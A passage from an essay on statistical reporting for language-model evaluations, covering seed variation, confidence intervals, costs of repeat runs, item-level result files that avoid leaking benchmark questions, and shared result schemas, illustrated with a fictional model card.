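- Choice of checkpoint. The developer should state how many models it trained, how many it discarded, and which scores it used to choose among them. A recipe card, which lists failed runs, would provide part of this.
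- Item-level results. A file with one line per question lets others calculate the paired difference between this model and one that the developer never tested.

A claim about a method needs the score of every training run as well. Suppose the developer of the fictional card trains each method five times and gets these scores on GSM8K:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
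| Baseline | 78.4 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| New method | 79.9 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 |

The original card reported the first run of each method. Averaged over all runs, the lead is 0.9 points instead of 1.5, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to +2.0 from a t-test. This interval accounts for variation from training seeds and answer sampling, but not from the choice of questions. Readers can use the individual scores to check the calculation and see that no run collapsed.

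### What it costs

Calculating the intervals in the improved GSM8K row takes only a few minutes, because the developer already has the result for every question. Expense can justify avoiding repeated runs or extra training, but it doesn't justify omitting intervals.

The following estimates for the two 7-billion-parameter models on the fictional card assume 1,000 tokens per answer, a graphics processor (GPU) that generates 2,500 tokens a second and costs $3 an hour, and a judge that costs one cent per verdict. Evaluating both models once on all six benchmarks would take about four GPU-hours.

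| Addition | Who should do it | Extra work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, paired differences, settings and item-level scores | Everyone | A short script and a note | Nothing |
| Judging each pair of answers in both orders | Everyone with chat benchmarks | 2,610 verdicts | $26 |
| Four more runs of GSM8K, IFEval and GPQA Diamond | Anyone who can afford it | 16,464 answers | $6 |
| Four more verdicts in each order | Large developers | 20,880 verdicts | $210 |
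| Four more training runs per method | Anyone making a method claim | About 175 GPU-hours and 10,440 verdicts | $630 |

The figure for training assumes a DPO stage about as large as the one for Olmo Hybrid, with 260,000 pairs of answers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running the frozen reference model adds two. For 520 million tokens, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 20 hours on a processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Real training is less efficient and could easily need several times more compute, but this would still be small compared with pretraining a model of this size.

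Evaluating reasoning models and agents can take much more compute. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer needs roughly ten times as much as a similar model that writes 1,000, and an agent may work on a single task for hours. Repeating a frontier model's full post-training to measure seed variation is unrealistic. Its developer can instead post-train a smaller model from the same family with several seeds, although the variation may differ at the larger size. The developer can also limit the claim to the released checkpoint.

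A small laboratory with no budget for repeat runs can still publish everything in the first row of the table. Reporting "one evaluation run, one training run" is useful because it shows readers which sources of variation the developer never measured.

### Crowded tables

One extra column with the margin for a paired difference would help most readers more than an interval for every score, which would make the table hard to read on a card as large as Ai2's for Olmo Hybrid. On the fictional card, the column would show ±1.9 points for GSM8K, ±0.7 for MMLU and ±5.6 for GPQA Diamond. Readers would see that a one-point gap might matter on MMLU but means very little on GPQA Diamond.

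With more than two models, the margin differs from pair to pair, so the developer can print the largest margin in each row and put the exact values in a separate file. Using the largest margin makes some real differences look uncertain, which is a smaller fault than making chance differences look real. It doesn't correct for searching through many pairs, so the developer should state in the note how many comparisons the table allows.

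Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and found that the policy specialists wanted short, plain conclusions while the technical evaluators wanted the full configuration. Their software therefore presents the same record to technical readers as a list of missing settings and to policy readers as a sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Model cards could similarly show a short table and link to a complete file.

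### Intervals that leave out bias

A narrow confidence interval can make a misleading score look trustworthy. In OpenAI's o3 report, for example, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Confidence intervals around the two 59% scores could have been accurate without revealing this.

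Confidence intervals also don't account for bias in judges and answer extractors. This is a good reason to state what an interval excludes but a weak reason to omit the interval, since a score without one has the same bias and looks more exact.

Developers can also measure some of these effects by changing one condition and reporting the new score. A STREAM criterion already requires reports to either give results from important variations of the test or state that the developer didn't try any. For a comparison before and after DPO, the most informative variations would be a second answer extractor and a second judge. If the new method leads by 1.5 points with one extractor and trails with another, the choice of extractor is a bigger concern than the confidence interval.

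### Publishing item-level results without leaking the test

Item-level files can leave out the text of the questions, because a paired comparison needs only a question number and a 1 or 0 for each model. The results of one checkpoint on all 17,405 questions of the fictional card would fit in about two kilobytes. Including the questions could spoil a benchmark, because later models might train on them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

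For a private multiple-choice test, the results file shouldn't include the option the model chose, because an entry with "B" and a score of 1 reveals the correct answer. The benchmark's owner should assign the question numbers so that everyone uses the same ones and readers can match the results of two developers.

A developer that doesn't want to release even this much can publish, for each important comparison, how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong (89 and 69 on GSM8K). If the questions are independent, readers need only these two counts and the total number of questions to compute the paired interval and run McNemar's test. For grouped questions, they would need the counts for each group.

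Full transcripts are more useful for finding extraction errors, but they are riskier to publish. For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The same arrangement would suit private benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks on the fictional card are already public, so publishing their transcripts would reveal little that isn't online.

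### Shared formats for results

Item-level files are easier to use if everyone writes them in the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common schema and a community repository. According to Reuel and colleagues, the schema holds overall scores and results for individual questions, along with settings such as temperature, top-p and the prompt template. Converters translate the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect AI, three widely used evaluation programs.

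If a record includes results for individual questions, readers can calculate confidence intervals and paired differences even if the submitter did not. Records copied from a headline table contain only the average, so the format's usefulness depends on how many developers submit their original files instead of leaving others to copy their tables.

*Evaluation Cards* builds on this repository by adding descriptions of the benchmarks and specifying what each score refers to. For a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH", for instance, it identifies the particular 500-question version used, the organisation that reported the score and the scoring rule. This would resolve ambiguities such as the one in the "GPQA" row on Ai2's card.

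It is less helpful with uncertainty. The reproducibility check does not cover seeds or hardware, and the comparability check flags two scores that differ by more than 5%, regardless of benchmark size. If that means five percentage points, two single runs of the same model on GPQA Diamond, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.9 points, would exceed the threshold about 22% of the time. On MMLU, two scores could differ by 3 points, far more than repeated runs could explain, without being flagged.

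Of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, 94 exceeded the threshold. Without question counts and numbers of runs, nobody can tell how many of those 94 disagreements come from different settings and how many from chance. A threshold based on the standard errors of the two scores would separate these causes much better. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so most published scores have had no such check.

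Hugging Face also lets developers attach machine-readable evaluation results to a model card. The long-standing version of this metadata, called the model index, has fields for the benchmark, its revision, the metric and the value, but no dedicated field for an interval or the number of runs. A developer can add both to the text of the card, but a leaderboard that reads only the metadata will still rank the models by their scores alone.
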